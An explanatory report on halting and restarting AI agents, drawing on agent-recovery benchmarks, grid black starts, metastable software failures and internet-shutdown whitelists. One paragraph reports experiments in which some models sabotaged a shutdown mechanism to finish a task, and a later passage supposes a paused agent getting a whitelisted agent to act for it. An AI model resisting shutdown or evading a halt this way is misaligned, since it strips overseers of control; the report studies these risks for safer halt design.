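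A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's progress. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's working context and its environment, such as its files, and keeps a record of lessons from earlier attempts. But a checkpoint on the plant's server cannot restore the airline's records. If the program saved one just before paying for the flight and restarts from there, it may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several projects from 2026 found this flaw. A remedy called ACRFence keeps a separate log of irreversible actions and checks it after a restore, but someone must first identify which actions are irreversible.

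Restarting an agent from an older checkpoint can also restore permissions it has already used. If a manager approved one payment and the agent made it, a checkpoint saved before the payment will still show the approval as unused. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, lists this among the known failures. Only 27 of the 435 works it classified offered any way to roll back an agent's actions.

### How well agents recover in tests

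*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of recovery. It gave agents 12 office tasks, such as renewing a subscription or transferring money, and ran every trial twice with the same random seed. One run went normally. In the other, the server made the requested change but the agent never received its confirmation.

Agents running on two small open-weight models completed 83.5% of normal runs. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do. Agents that simply tried again caused duplicate actions, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of trials. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79.2% of normal runs, but with plain retries they recovered in only 21.5% of the tasks they could otherwise do.

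Most of the difference came from the servers. Only three of the 12 tasks used a server that recognised idempotency keys. When the team added key support to the servers for all 12, the commercial models' recovery rate rose to 97.2% and the duplicates disappeared.

Faults in the middle of a change were much harder to repair. On the four tasks that allowed this test, neither retries nor idempotency keys led to a recovery. Checking the server's state before retrying worked in 25.9% of cases, with all the successes in a single task. In another task, the interrupted change left behind a lock file in Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Git uses lock files to keep two changes from colliding, and the leftover file blocked the agent from finishing its change.

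The services were simulated, and 12 tasks are too few to establish how often real agents would fail. The agents could also retry immediately, whereas after a halt of several days, a server may have discarded the key and a person may have finished the job by hand.

The damage also depends on where the halt happens. If the provider withdraws the model during a payment, the program that carries out the model's instructions keeps running and can receive the airline's reply. If the cloud stops, the program stops too and the reply is lost. Suppose each booking takes ten minutes, including six seconds of waiting for payment replies. A cloud halt would then interrupt about 1% of agents during those six seconds, or 1,000 out of 100,000, and leave them unable to tell whether they had paid.

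Perera and colleagues tested compensation with a group booking. An agent had to book flights for three people, but the test made the third booking fail, so the agent had to cancel the first two. Their system, RAC, logs every action, retries after a failure, looks for an alternative and, if nothing works, runs the compensating actions in reverse order. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, and SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole job in advance, succeeded in one. A standard agent failed all three, even with written instructions on how to recover.

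When GPT-5.4, a more advanced model, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, every system failed all three runs. The ranking means little with so few runs, but the results give no reason to assume that a more capable model will clean up what it leaves behind.

If RAC finds no compensating action for a step, it treats the step as having nothing to undo, which would be wrong for the visa fee. In the group-booking test, RAC used an AI model to work out which action cancels which. With that model halted, RAC could cancel bookings only if a developer had already listed the pairs of actions and where to find details such as the confirmation number.

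### Stopping in order, as a chemical plant does

Abruptly stopping a chemical plant can cause the accident the stop was meant to prevent. Perez explains that the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and that cutting the power can set off a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Under American workplace law, even a court order halting an operation because of imminent danger must allow for a shutdown "in a safe and orderly manner". A parallel environmental rule, which CustomsMobile's *Operating procedures* reprints, requires written instructions that specify when an emergency shutdown is necessary and assign it to qualified operators.

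When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it also let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. A halt of booking agents could likewise block new trips at once but let an agent wait a minute for an airline's reply.

A system at rest can still depend on a running process to keep it safe. In July 2013, an oil train was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, when its lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, the air brakes lost pressure, and too few hand brakes were set to hold the train. It rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Halting an AI agent can cause a similar problem on a far smaller scale. If an agent renews a hotel hold every evening, the hold lapses on the first night after someone switches the agent off.

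Researchers have begun to define a safe stop for AI agents. In the tests that *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes, an agent passes if it holds or cancels its queued actions, saves a checkpoint, reports its status and waits for explicit permission to resume. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a pause that can also end when a timer runs out. A timer makes sense while a system checks one doubtful payment, but it would be dangerous in a safety halt because the agent could resume with the fault still there.

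The strongest objection to an orderly stop is that it gives a faulty agent more time to do damage. Some agents may also resist. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, though he notes that resistance was much rarer in realistic situations than in these artificial ones. Still, it would be unwise to make an orderly stop depend on the faulty agent.

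An ordinary program could handle the tasks a halted agent leaves unfinished, with permission to cancel bookings but not to make them. It would collect outstanding replies, release unpaid holds and give a person a list of everything still open, sorted by deadline. It should not cancel everything immediately, because even a 20-minute halt would make the plant lose a trip it still wanted. The program would have to run on a system that the halt does not shut down.

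Some of this work can happen before the agent acts. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out how to reverse an action and shows the steps to whoever has to approve the action. The plant's manager would then see that the hotel is easy to cancel but the visa fee can't be refunded.

### Who pays for a halted agent's promises

A contract an agent has made will usually still bind the person or firm it acted for after the agent is halted. The agent can't owe anything itself because it is not a legal person. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract that no person has reviewed. In the booking example, the plant would owe the hotel whatever the cancellation terms require.

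Contract law can excuse a party from performing when a government order prevents it from doing so. But an order to withdraw an AI model doesn't prevent the plant from paying a hotel by hand, so this excuse would probably fail. It would be stronger if the payment rail itself were halted, at least as an excuse for paying late.

A Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, shows what can go wrong when one part of an automated market stops. In April 2017 the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine failed to update some login details, and its own trading program stopped placing new orders. Few offers remained, and the exchange's software forced some customers to trade with the firm B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. The trial court held that this broke Quoine's contract with B2C2, because the terms made completed trades irreversible, and the Court of Appeal agreed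 in 2020.

An operator that reverses other people's deals to clean up after a halt could therefore become liable. The judges looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote its trading program, which followed fixed rules. That reasoning may be harder to apply to an AI model whose choices nobody could have predicted.

Card protection offers the owner limited help. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but a plant that gave its agent a card has probably authorised the agent's purchases. The signed mandates in some agent-payment schemes could help prove whether a purchase followed the owner's instructions, but they don't by themselves settle who pays for a flight that became useless because a halt prevented the visa appointment.

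*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in, which may be the firm deploying it, the platform provider or both. By that rule, much of any clean-up in June would have fallen to customers who ran their own agents, since Anthropic controlled the model but not their programs. This may be practical, because the customer has the logins and booking references, but it is hard on a small firm that had no say in the halt.

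The guidance is not binding, and legislation barely addresses the question. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez notes that it does not define that state. He examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and none fully sets out what an operator must preserve when it stops a system. For now, the plant would have to settle such matters in its contract with the firm that runs its agent, including who cancels open bookings after a halt, how soon, and who pays for a missed deadline.

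## Restarting after everything has stopped

Restarting after a halt can cause further damage. The backlog of work arrives all at once at machines that have lost their temporary data, connections or power, and the service may fail again even though the original fault is gone. Electricity companies have long had procedures for restarting. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 tested those procedures across both countries, and the official reports record the restart almost hour by hour.

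### From one substation to the whole of Spain

Most power stations need electricity to start generating, because their pumps, fans and control systems have to run first. A black start, which restarts a grid without outside power, therefore begins at the few stations that can start on their own. These are often hydroelectric, since a battery or small diesel generator is enough to open the gates and let water turn the turbine. Each station energises a nearby line and supplies a few customers, forming an electrical island.

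On a power island, a section of the grid running on its own, generation and consumption have to match from second to second. If operators connect a whole city to one small station, the frequency drops, protective equipment disconnects the station and the island loses power again. Operators therefore add customers in steps and bring in more generators between steps. They can join two islands only after synchronising them, which means matching the voltage, frequency and timing of their alternating currents.

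The Iberian grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. Spain restored power in separate islands, some around its connections to France and Morocco, whose grids were still live, and others around its own hydroelectric stations. The table follows the chronology in the Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, except for the 04:00 entry, which comes from the grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

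| Local time | Stage in Spain |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The grid collapses |
| 12:44 | Power arrives from France at Hernani, in the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | Power arrives from Morocco |
| 13:07 | The first customers, around Irun, get 31 megawatts |
| 14:34 | The southern island, which had lost its Moroccan supply, starts again |
| 14:46 | All nuclear plants have outside power for their own equipment |
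| 15:14 | The first thermal generating unit connects |
| 17:49 to 19:53 | The main islands join |
| 23:32 | 21 thermal units are running |
| 04:00 | Every substation on the transmission grid is live |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of demand is back |
| 14:36 | The state of emergency ends |

Half of Spain's electricity demand had been restored by 22:30 or by about 23:30; the government's report gives both times. The cause was over within two minutes, so nearly all the hours without electricity were spent restarting the grid. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes that people regarded even this recovery as a masterstroke for an outage of that size.

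Portugal had more trouble restarting. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, reports that Portugal's two black-start stations succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed. A line from Spain was energized at 18:36, which sped up the work, and the Portuguese transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next day.

Several Spanish power stations that were required to start without outside power couldn't do so stably, and joined the grid only when power reached them from elsewhere. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises ENTSO-E's final report of March 2026, local restarts failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and three other areas. Solar panels made some islands (sections of the grid running separately) harder to keep stable, because operators could neither see nor control many of the panels. When a line was re-energised,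 the panels along it could start feeding in power that the island didn't need.

Some of the delay occurred because distribution companies could not operate some substations remotely, even after power had reached them, and crews had to drive there. Phone contact between control centres and crews was poor. ENTSO-E's experts now want realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years, rules for reconnecting solar panels, and 24 hours of voice communication that does not rely on public networks.

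### Starting a computing service cold

A computing service that restarts after a complete stop goes through a cold start, with empty caches, no live connections and a backlog of requests. A cache stores recent answers so that the system doesn't have to work them out again. Suppose a web shop gets 5,000 requests a second and its cache answers 90% of them. The database handles the other 500 and could manage 1,000. After a restart the cache is empty, so all 5,000 requests go to the database. If the database's answers arrive after the shop's program has timed out, and the program discards them, the cache never fills.

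On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from each other, taking Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline for about six hours. The failure also disabled many of the tools engineers would have used to fix it, so staff had to go to the data centres in person. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, wrote afterwards that power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts. Switching everything back on at once could have endangered the electrical systems and the caches, so engineers restored services gradually. They had practised this in drills that took a whole data centre or region offline, but had never run a drill that took down the entire network connecting the data centres.

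### When the overload outlives its cause

Unlike ordinary overload, a metastable failure continues after the extra demand ends, because the system's reaction to the overload keeps producing more work. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes the pattern, drawing on about ten years of running very large systems. The paper distinguishes the trigger, such as a short network fault, from the sustaining effect that keeps the system overloaded once the trigger has gone. The failure can happen without broken hardware, a wrong setting or a software bug. The root cause is often a feature added to make the system more efficient or reliable, like the shop's cache.

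Brooker (2021), an engineer who reviewed the paper on his blog, thought it important but less new than it claimed, because control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well. The name has still been useful, because it gave people a term to look for in old incident reports. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) found 22 cases at 11 organisations and attributed at least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages in a decade to metastable failures. Retries helped sustain more than half of the 22 cases. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours.

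These figures don't show how likely a restart is to go wrong, because companies mostly publish reports on their worst failures and rarely on smooth restarts. But Huang and colleagues also sort the triggers into those that raise demand and those that cut capacity, and ending a blanket halt plausibly does both, because customers send all their delayed requests while the caches are still empty.

### One hour stopped, five hours to catch up

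Suppose a service receives 100 requests a second and can handle 120. After a one-hour halt, 360,000 requests are waiting. New ones keep coming, so only 20 a second of the capacity is free for the backlog:

clearing time = backlog ÷ (capacity − arrivals) = 360,000 ÷ (120 − 100) = 18,000 seconds, or five hours

Suppose a service receives 100 requests an hour, can handle 120, and is halted for one hour while requests keep arriving. It reopens with a backlog of 100 and takes five hours to clear it, so the one-hour halt causes six hours of delays. If the service handles requests in order, somebody who arrives just as it reopens waits 50 minutes. The recovery time depends heavily on spare capacity. With a capacity of 150 an hour, the backlog clears in two hours, and with 105 it takes twenty.

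Now suppose each client resends its request once if it gets no answer within a minute, and the service can't recognise the copy, so it does the work twice. The backlog at reopening is then 720,000 requests. Clients that arrive later also wait more than a minute, so they send copies too, and the service receives 200 requests a second when it can handle only 120.

| New requests a second | Copies | Waiting at reopening | Arriving each second | What happens |
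|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 360,000 | 100 | Clears in 5 hours |
| 100 | One per client | 720,000 | 200 | Grows by 288,000 an hour |
| 50 | None | 180,000 | 50 | Clears in 43 minutes |
| 50 | One per client | 360,000 | 100 | Clears in 5 hours |

In the second row the service never recovers by itself, although it handled the same 100 customers a second before the halt. No customer waited a minute then, so none sent copies of their requests. When each client sends one copy, the service can recover by itself only if new requests stay below 60 a second, half its capacity. On a normal day it would be 83% busy and look fine to an operator.

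Retries also multiply along a dependency chain. According to ACM Queue, services in a data centre depend on one another and each has its own timeouts and retries, which can lead to cascading delays and failures. If three services in a row each try three times, one request at the top can become 27 at the bottom.

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 shows how much time it can add when many copies of a program restart at once. According to Google's incident report, a policy entry with blank fields crashed Service Control, the program that checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota. The entry had spread worldwide within seconds. Engineers finished switching off the faulty check about 40 minutes after the outage began, and smaller regions recovered first. But in us-central1, a large region in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded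 their shared database. Google had to limit how many started at once and move some traffic to other databases. Full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes, so the restart may have added two hours. Amazon's recovery in October 2025 was slow for a similar reason.

### Letting the work back in

Google acknowledges in its report that Service Control lacked the usual protection, randomised exponential backoff. With backoff, a client that fails waits one second before retrying, then two, then four and so on, plus a random amount each time so that clients don't all return at once. This removes the worst peak. If the 360,000 waiting clients return at random within one minute, the service gets 6,000 extra requests a second instead of 360,000 in a single second, but it can still handle only 120. The clients would have to spread their return over five hours to fit into the spare capacity,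 and few programs wait that long.

The service therefore also needs an admission limit, which turns away requests beyond a set rate before doing any real work on them. Operators cut load in this or a similar way in over half of the incidents Huang and colleagues studied. Limiting retries also helps. If clients may send only one retry for every ten new requests, the service in the example gets 110 requests a second and can slowly catch up.

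An operator who discards the whole queue can serve new customers immediately. This helps to the extent that the discarded work no longer matters, because the people who requested it may ask again, and if they all do, the backlog returns.

Whoever restarts a system has to decide what to serve first. Spain's operators had secured outside power for the nuclear plants by 14:46, long before most homes had electricity. A computing service can put urgent requests first, or it can serve the newest requests first and use only spare capacity for the old ones. Serving the newest first is unfair to the clients who have waited longest, but those clients may have given up, in which case work on their requests would be wasted.

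Stock exchanges have a different solution, because old orders can be harmful as well as numerous. Before trading resumes, many exchanges hold a reopening auction. They collect orders for some minutes without executing any, let traders change or withdraw them, and then carry out as many trades as possible at a single price. Suppose buyers want 300 shares at up to $52, 200 at up to $50 and 400 at up to $48, while sellers offer 200 shares at $47 or more, 300 at $49 or more and 300 at $51 or more. At $50, buyers want 500 shares and sellers offer 500, so all 500 trade. At $48 only 200 would trade, and at $51 only 300. Without the auction, the first seller to reconnect might have sold at the price set in a forgotten order.

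Engineers can also test a restart with a model. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing formulas, simulations and imitation services to predict when a service is vulnerable to metastable failure, and *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simple model for the same purpose. An operator that expects to be ordered to halt could run such a model beforehand, but it would need a realistic estimate of how often its customers' programs retry. It may not have one, because those programs belong to the customers.

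### AI agents that resume together

Nobody seems to have published measurements of a large population of AI agents resuming at once, so everything about agents here is inferred from how power grids, exchanges and ordinary software restart.

The model provider would probably face a cold start too. Providers can temporarily store the processing they have already done on a long conversation, so that the next round trip takes much less computation. After a halt of several hours those stored copies may be gone, and each agent's first request would require processing the whole conversation again. This extra work would reduce the provider's capacity just when demand was highest.

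Outdated prices and stock counts cause problems later in a restart. Suppose 200 agents had each found the same bearing at $180 before the halt, and the distributor has 40 left. If they all resume by placing the order, 160 will fail and turn to the next distributor at once. The other 40 may pay today's price of $240 when they were only approved to pay $180. An agent's program can prevent this by checking the price again before it pays, but 200 programs doing so in the same second add to the load on the distributor's site. A reopening auction would work for identical goods such as computing time, but it is a poor fit for a bearing that one factory needs on Thursday and another can wait a month for.

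Logins often expire after about an hour, so after a halt thousands of agents may ask the same login service for new ones at once. Software can usually renew a login by itself, with a random delay to spread out the requests, but a person's approval should be renewed only by a person. Suppose a purchasing manager gets ten approval requests an hour and can check twelve. After a halt of one eight-hour working day, 80 requests are waiting. Because new ones keep arriving, the manager can reduce the backlog by only two an hour. Clearing it would take 40 working hours, which makes the manager more likely to approve requests unread.

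Duplicated work could cost more than the halt did. In the earlier example of a four-hour halt, the parts distributor lost $4,000 in sales, and customers' staff placed $8,000 of the delayed orders by hand. If those customers' agents resume without checking, they order the same parts again, and the distributor has to ship $8,000 of unwanted goods, take them back and refund them. Idempotency keys would not prevent this, because a person's order carries no key that matches the agent's. The agent has to look through recent orders, or ask someone, before it continues.

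These risks are a strong reason to reopen in stages. Agents could first come back with read-only access so they can compare their unfinished tasks with what has happened since. The operator could then let a small group, chosen partly by deadline, start to act, and add more only while error rates and waiting times stayed normal. The first group would also help show whether the repair had worked. If 2% of agents had the original fault and it is still there, a random 1,000 out of 100,000 would include about 20 faulty ones, which should be enough to notice and few enough to clean up after. The licensed banks of March 1933 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 also came back group by group, though for reasons of trust rather than load.

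Restarting in stages prolongs the disruption for customers. If the operator starts with 1% of agents and doubles the share every 15 minutes, everyone is back after an hour and three quarters. The agents still shut out at each stage add up to as much lost agent time as another 86 minutes of complete halt. That seems reasonable after a serious fault or a long stop. After a ten-minute halt with a known and harmless cause, random delays and an admission limit would probably do less damage than a staged restart.

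A provider that uses AI agents to watch its own systems might unintentionally halt those agents too. It would then need staff who can read the logs and raise the limits by hand during the restart.

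## Exceptions: whitelists and domestic networks

A provider that wants some agents to keep running during a halt has to exempt them beforehand. Governments have made similar exceptions to internet shutdowns. A whitelist names the only sites or services that people can still reach. A domestic network keeps connections within a country working while the government blocks foreign ones. Some governments also sell or grant wider access to selected groups of users. Shutdowns in Kashmir, Iran and Russia show how hard it is to make exceptions work and who tends to get them.

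### Kashmir's list of 301 entries

When mobile data returned to Kashmir in January 2020, the regional government allowed access only to sites on a whitelist, which had 153 entries on 18 January and 301 on 24 January. The Tribune describes weekly revisions to the list. According to The Wire, the order allowed government websites and sites for "essential services, e-banking, etc", but no social media.

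Lakshané and Waghre (2020), in *Analysis of URLs Whitelisted in Jammu and Kashmir*, tested each listed site in a browser set to load only from the listed addresses. Thirty-one entries were duplicates, invalid or too vague to test. Of the other 270, 58 were usable, 68 worked without some important features, and 144 were practically useless. In total, 42% of the 301 entries were at least partly usable.

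| Type of site | Usable | Partly usable | Not usable | Could not test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Email | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Education | 7 | 14 | 25 | 0 |
| News | 19 | 17 | 18 | 6 |
| Travel | 3 | 1 | 13 | 3 |
| All 301 entries | 58 | 68 | 144 | 31 |

Most of the failures came from the way web pages are built. A typical page on a phone makes about 70 requests, many to addresses other than the one the user typed. On a parts distributor's site, the text might come from the typed address, the search script from an outside company, the map of collection points from another company, and the login page from a second address owned by the distributor. If only the typed address is on the whitelist, the page opens, but the search button does nothing, the map stays blank and nobody can log in to order.

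The whitelist included the main website of the bank ICICI but not the separate address where its customers log in. E-banking was one of the list's stated purposes, yet the login page opened for only two of the 15 banking sites. The local public works department's site loaded perfectly because it fetched nothing from other sites.

Lakshané and Waghre did not test phone apps or reproduce Kashmir's 2G speeds in their browser. At those speeds, the seven streaming services on the list would have been useless anyway. Internet providers also had to interpret entries such as "Gov.in", since it was unclear whether this covered the separate addresses of individual departments. The government held providers responsible for keeping unlisted sites blocked, so they had good reason to interpret such entries narrowly.

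The choice of sites seemed arbitrary. The list included the Canadian and British versions of Google but not the Indian one, and the shopping site Flipkart but not its competitor Snapdeal.

### Iran's domestic network and its paid tiers

Iran's National Information Network connects users to servers inside the country. When the international gateway is blocked, a customer in Shiraz can still reach a bank in Tehran. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka call this network the foundation for prolonged shutdowns, though they measured from abroad and could not observe the network itself.

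In January 2026 the Iranian authorities at first cut the domestic network too, along with landlines and privileged phone connections, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*. After the blackout they let some foreign services through, including Google Search, ChatGPT and GitHub, but traffic was only about a quarter of its earlier level.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the authorities again blocked foreign connections but left the domestic network running. Filterwatch, a digital-rights group that opposes these policies, reports in *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) that domestic services had very little disruption in the first days. Iranian news agencies published a list of sites people could still use, including search engines, maps, messaging apps and government websites.

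Some people could also buy or otherwise get a connection to the outside world. The table combines Filterwatch's account with Payande's *The price of access* (2026), which draws on ten interviews in Iran, and DW's *In Iran, internet access becomes a luxury for the few* (2026).

| Access | Who had it | What it reached | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic network | The general public | Local sites, banking and approved apps | Ordinary tariffs |
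| "White" SIM cards | Officials, state-linked media and other chosen people | The wider internet | No published price |
| Internet Pro | Firms with a licence, chamber of commerce members, start-ups, retailers | Some foreign services; these varied by user | About $11 for the first 50 gigabytes |
| Black-market connection settings | Anyone who could find and afford them | The open internet, unreliably | 4 to 7 million rials a gigabyte |

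At the exchange rate Filterwatch used, the black-market price was about $2.50 to $4.40 a gigabyte, or 11 to 20 times the price of Internet Pro. Before the war, people paid about 100,000 rials a gigabyte to get around the filters.

Reuters (2026) reports that Internet Pro began with 500 users and that by 28 April Iran's Supreme National Security Council had approved it as a temporary scheme for businesses. Filterwatch's *From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* (2026) explains that applicants gave their national ID and documents such as a business licence, and the operator then tied their access to a specific address. This made every user traceable. DW reports that the scheme left out students and women who supported their families by selling food or clothes online. Access was also uneven within eligible professions. A linguistics professor in Tehran told AFP that colleagues had received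 an offer but he had not, so he had reliable access only on campus (Gulf News, *Selective web access leaves most Iranians offline as elites log back on*).

The authorities could also withdraw these privileges. On 13 March they restricted the white SIM cards that oil ministry staff used for oil transactions, and other holders reported losing access too, according to Filterwatch's *Is Iran Bracing for a Repeat of January?* (2026).

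By then services inside Iran were failing as well. The messaging apps Bale and Rubika went down on 14 and 15 March, and a third, Eitaa, said it would delete files over 50 megabytes because it was short of storage. The ride-hailing app Snapp had repeated outages. Two large banks, Melli and Sepah, were offline for more than a week, and many cash machines were out of order or empty. One Tehran resident told Filterwatch that the police couldn't check a number plate because their system was down.

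Not all of these problems can be blamed on the loss of foreign connections. State media attributed the bank failures to hardware changes, while according to another report, Melli had shut down its servers to avoid a cyberattack. The country was also under bombardment. Eitaa's storage problem is easier to connect with the shutdown, because users of foreign messengers had few other places to go.

### Russia's whitelist for mobile shutdowns

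Russia has regularly cut mobile internet across the country since May 2025, officially to hinder Ukrainian drones (Kolomychenko, 2025, *How Far Will the Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown?*). The digital ministry published its first whitelist on 5 September 2025, which included government sites, the largest online marketplaces and banking services. The list had grown to over 500 services by the following spring, according to Mail.ru's *Минцифры добавило в «белый список» сайтов отдельные службы доставки*, and to more than 900 by November 2026. Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026) quotes the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, as saying the list could not grow forever because of technical limits at the phone companies.

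Shadayev had promised "all resources needed for life". In Interfax's *Russia's Digital Ministry to weekly update list of sites accessible* (2025), he said the ministry compiled the whitelist from a ranking of the most popular Russian sites. Federal and regional authorities can also propose entries, and the security agencies must agree to them. According to The Record, a listed company must keep its servers in Russia, route its traffic through Russian infrastructure and prevent users from hiding their addresses. Aris (2026), in *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent*, found no single public register and no open application process. The lists also vary by phone company and region.

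Payments have been a recurrent problem. During a shutdown of nearly three weeks in Moscow in early 2026, many retailers couldn't process mobile payments, according to Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026). The Independent's *The Kremlin says the internet is turned off to stop drone attacks* describes failed card payments on public transport and disconnected cash machines in 2025. One possible reason is that a shop's card terminal contacts a different address from the bank's website, so whitelisting the website wouldn't help. Even a whitelisted bank's website can fail. In late July 2026, the website of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, would not load on any of the four big mobile networks during restrictions, Aris reports.

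Some parents of diabetic children lost the apps that show them their child's blood sugar. The Insider's *Putin rejects calls to unblock glucose-monitoring apps during mobile internet shutdowns* reports that the president objected to foreign apps because he believed foreign software helped Ukraine find targets. In April 2026, however, www1.ru's *Survival Kit* listed FreeStyle Libre, a common glucose monitor, among newly approved medical apps and reported that they all processed data within Russia. That would help many families, but a mother quoted by The Insider said most diabetics whose insulin pumps adjust the dose automatically rely on unofficial software, which she expected the authorities would never approve.

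### Less harm each day, perhaps for more days

Exceptions help some people. An Iranian tech worker told AFP that he bought Internet Pro because he needed it to keep earning. Most Iranians could still use some banking services and local apps in the spring, whereas in the first days of the January blackout even landlines were down. Parents are better off if their child's glucose monitor is on the Russian whitelist.

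But a shutdown that does less damage is also easier to continue. Prakash argued in January that unequal access might let Iran's government deny most people the internet for longer. The blackout that followed lasted 86 days by Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's count, five times as long as January's, and the domestic network stayed on from the start. The war was an obvious reason for a longer shutdown, but the blackout continued for almost seven weeks after the fighting, which Payande says lasted 40 days. In April an official of the Tehran Chamber of Commerce asked why the restrictions had outlasted the ceasefire, according to bne IntelliNews.

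In November 2025, the Russian authorities began what was apparently the country's first permanent mobile internet shutdown, in parts of the Ulyanovsk region, according to *State control over the internet and digital platforms*, a publication of the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). By July 2026, only 30.5% of mobile sessions in central Russia ran without restrictions, and only about 12% did in the border regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod. Aris takes these figures from the monitoring company Vigo, which based them on about a billion sessions. The emergency measure had become normal, and it is hard to imagine people putting up with it if they had also lost access to their banks and taxis.

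A government can, however, keep up a long shutdown without exceptions. Kashmir had no mobile data for more than five months before the whitelist, and Tigray's disconnection lasted far longer. Governments that expect a long shutdown may also be more likely to make exceptions, because they have more reason to prepare them. The Iranian and Russian cases make it likely that exceptions prolong shutdowns, but they don't show how many of the 86 days Iran's exceptions added.

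Even some of those who could get special access criticised it. Iran's business chambers were one of the channels through which firms could apply, yet their leaders publicly called the scheme class-based. President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered public access to the global internet restored in late May, DW reports. Filterwatch had interpreted the government's April plan as a permanent end to that access, which was too pessimistic, at least in the short run.

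The evidence is stronger that exceptions favour established and well-connected organisations. A popularity ranking favours sites that are already large, and unlisted competitors lose customers during every shutdown, which lowers their ranking further. Kolomychenko reports that Russian firms left off the list have complained of unfair competition. Meduza's *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov’s channel to ‘white list’* (2026) reports that the April additions included a pro-government television channel and a political movement founded by Putin, as well as the search-and-rescue group LizaAlert. In Iran, state-linked news channels kept posting through both blackouts while independent outlets went silent.

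Human Rights Watch (2026) objects to whitelists altogether, arguing that a government cannot legitimately decide what is "essential" for an ordinary internet user. The glucose monitor case supports this objection, because the parents knew at once that the app was essential and officials took months to agree.

### Pausing only the "non-essential" agents

An authority facing faulty AI agents might order all but the essential ones to pause. The closest precedent is the partial return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, when the US government approved users by name.

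It is not obvious who should draw up such a list. A model provider knows its customers but often can't see what their agents are for. If customers decide, nearly all will call their agents essential. A regulator could choose the largest vendors in each field, much as Russia's ministry chose popular websites, but a small clinic that had built its own agent would then be left out, like the diabetics with unofficial software. It would be better to list tasks, such as ordering medicines, and let any organisation that does them apply before an emergency. Someone would also have to be on duty during the halt to add anything the list had missed.

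A whitelist would have to cover the services an essential agent depends on, as well as the agent itself. A hospital agent that reorders insulin, for example, needs an AI model, a rented server, a login service, the wholesaler's catalogue and a way to pay. The wholesaler may also use an agent to confirm stock, and if that agent is paused as non-essential, the order stops. As with cloud services, people may not discover some of these dependencies until something fails.

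The list could also get long. If 500 essential agents each call eight services, three of them common to all, the list may need up to 2,503 services (500 × 5 + 3) in addition to the agents, and people have to check every entry. The operator could find missing entries with a rehearsal like Lakshané and Waghre's, using a test environment to block everything not on the list and see which tasks fail.

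Alternatively, the exemption could travel with the request. The wholesaler's agent would stay paused for everyone except callers with a listed agent's credentials, the digital keys that prove who is calling. This would cover the whole chain without a long list, but would make those credentials extremely valuable.

In August 2026, Russia's digital ministry asked hosting companies to move whitelisted sites to separate blocks of addresses because unapproved organisations were using addresses on the list, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026). An industry source described sites that registered as online shops and later posted VPNs. A software firm whose hospital agent is whitelisted could similarly run other customers' work through that agent's key, or sell access to the key. A paused purchasing agent might not need to steal the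 key if it can get the hospital's agent to carry out its order.

An exempt agent can have the fault that caused the halt. If 2% of 100,000 agents are faulty and 5% are exempt, about 100 faulty agents keep running, and they do the work where mistakes matter most. A person should approve exempt agents' actions during the halt wherever there is time.

Separate credentials for essential work would limit abuse. If a hospital's emergency key can pay only the hospital's usual drug suppliers, up to its normal monthly spending, and expires after a few days unless someone renews it, a stolen copy would be of little use for anything else.

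## Choosing between a targeted and a blanket halt

Exempting essential agents makes a blanket halt less harmful, but someone still has to decide whether to stop all the others. For a targeted halt, people must first identify the faulty agents, which keep working during the search. A blanket halt takes effect at once but harms everyone else who uses the halt point.

### When stopping everything pays

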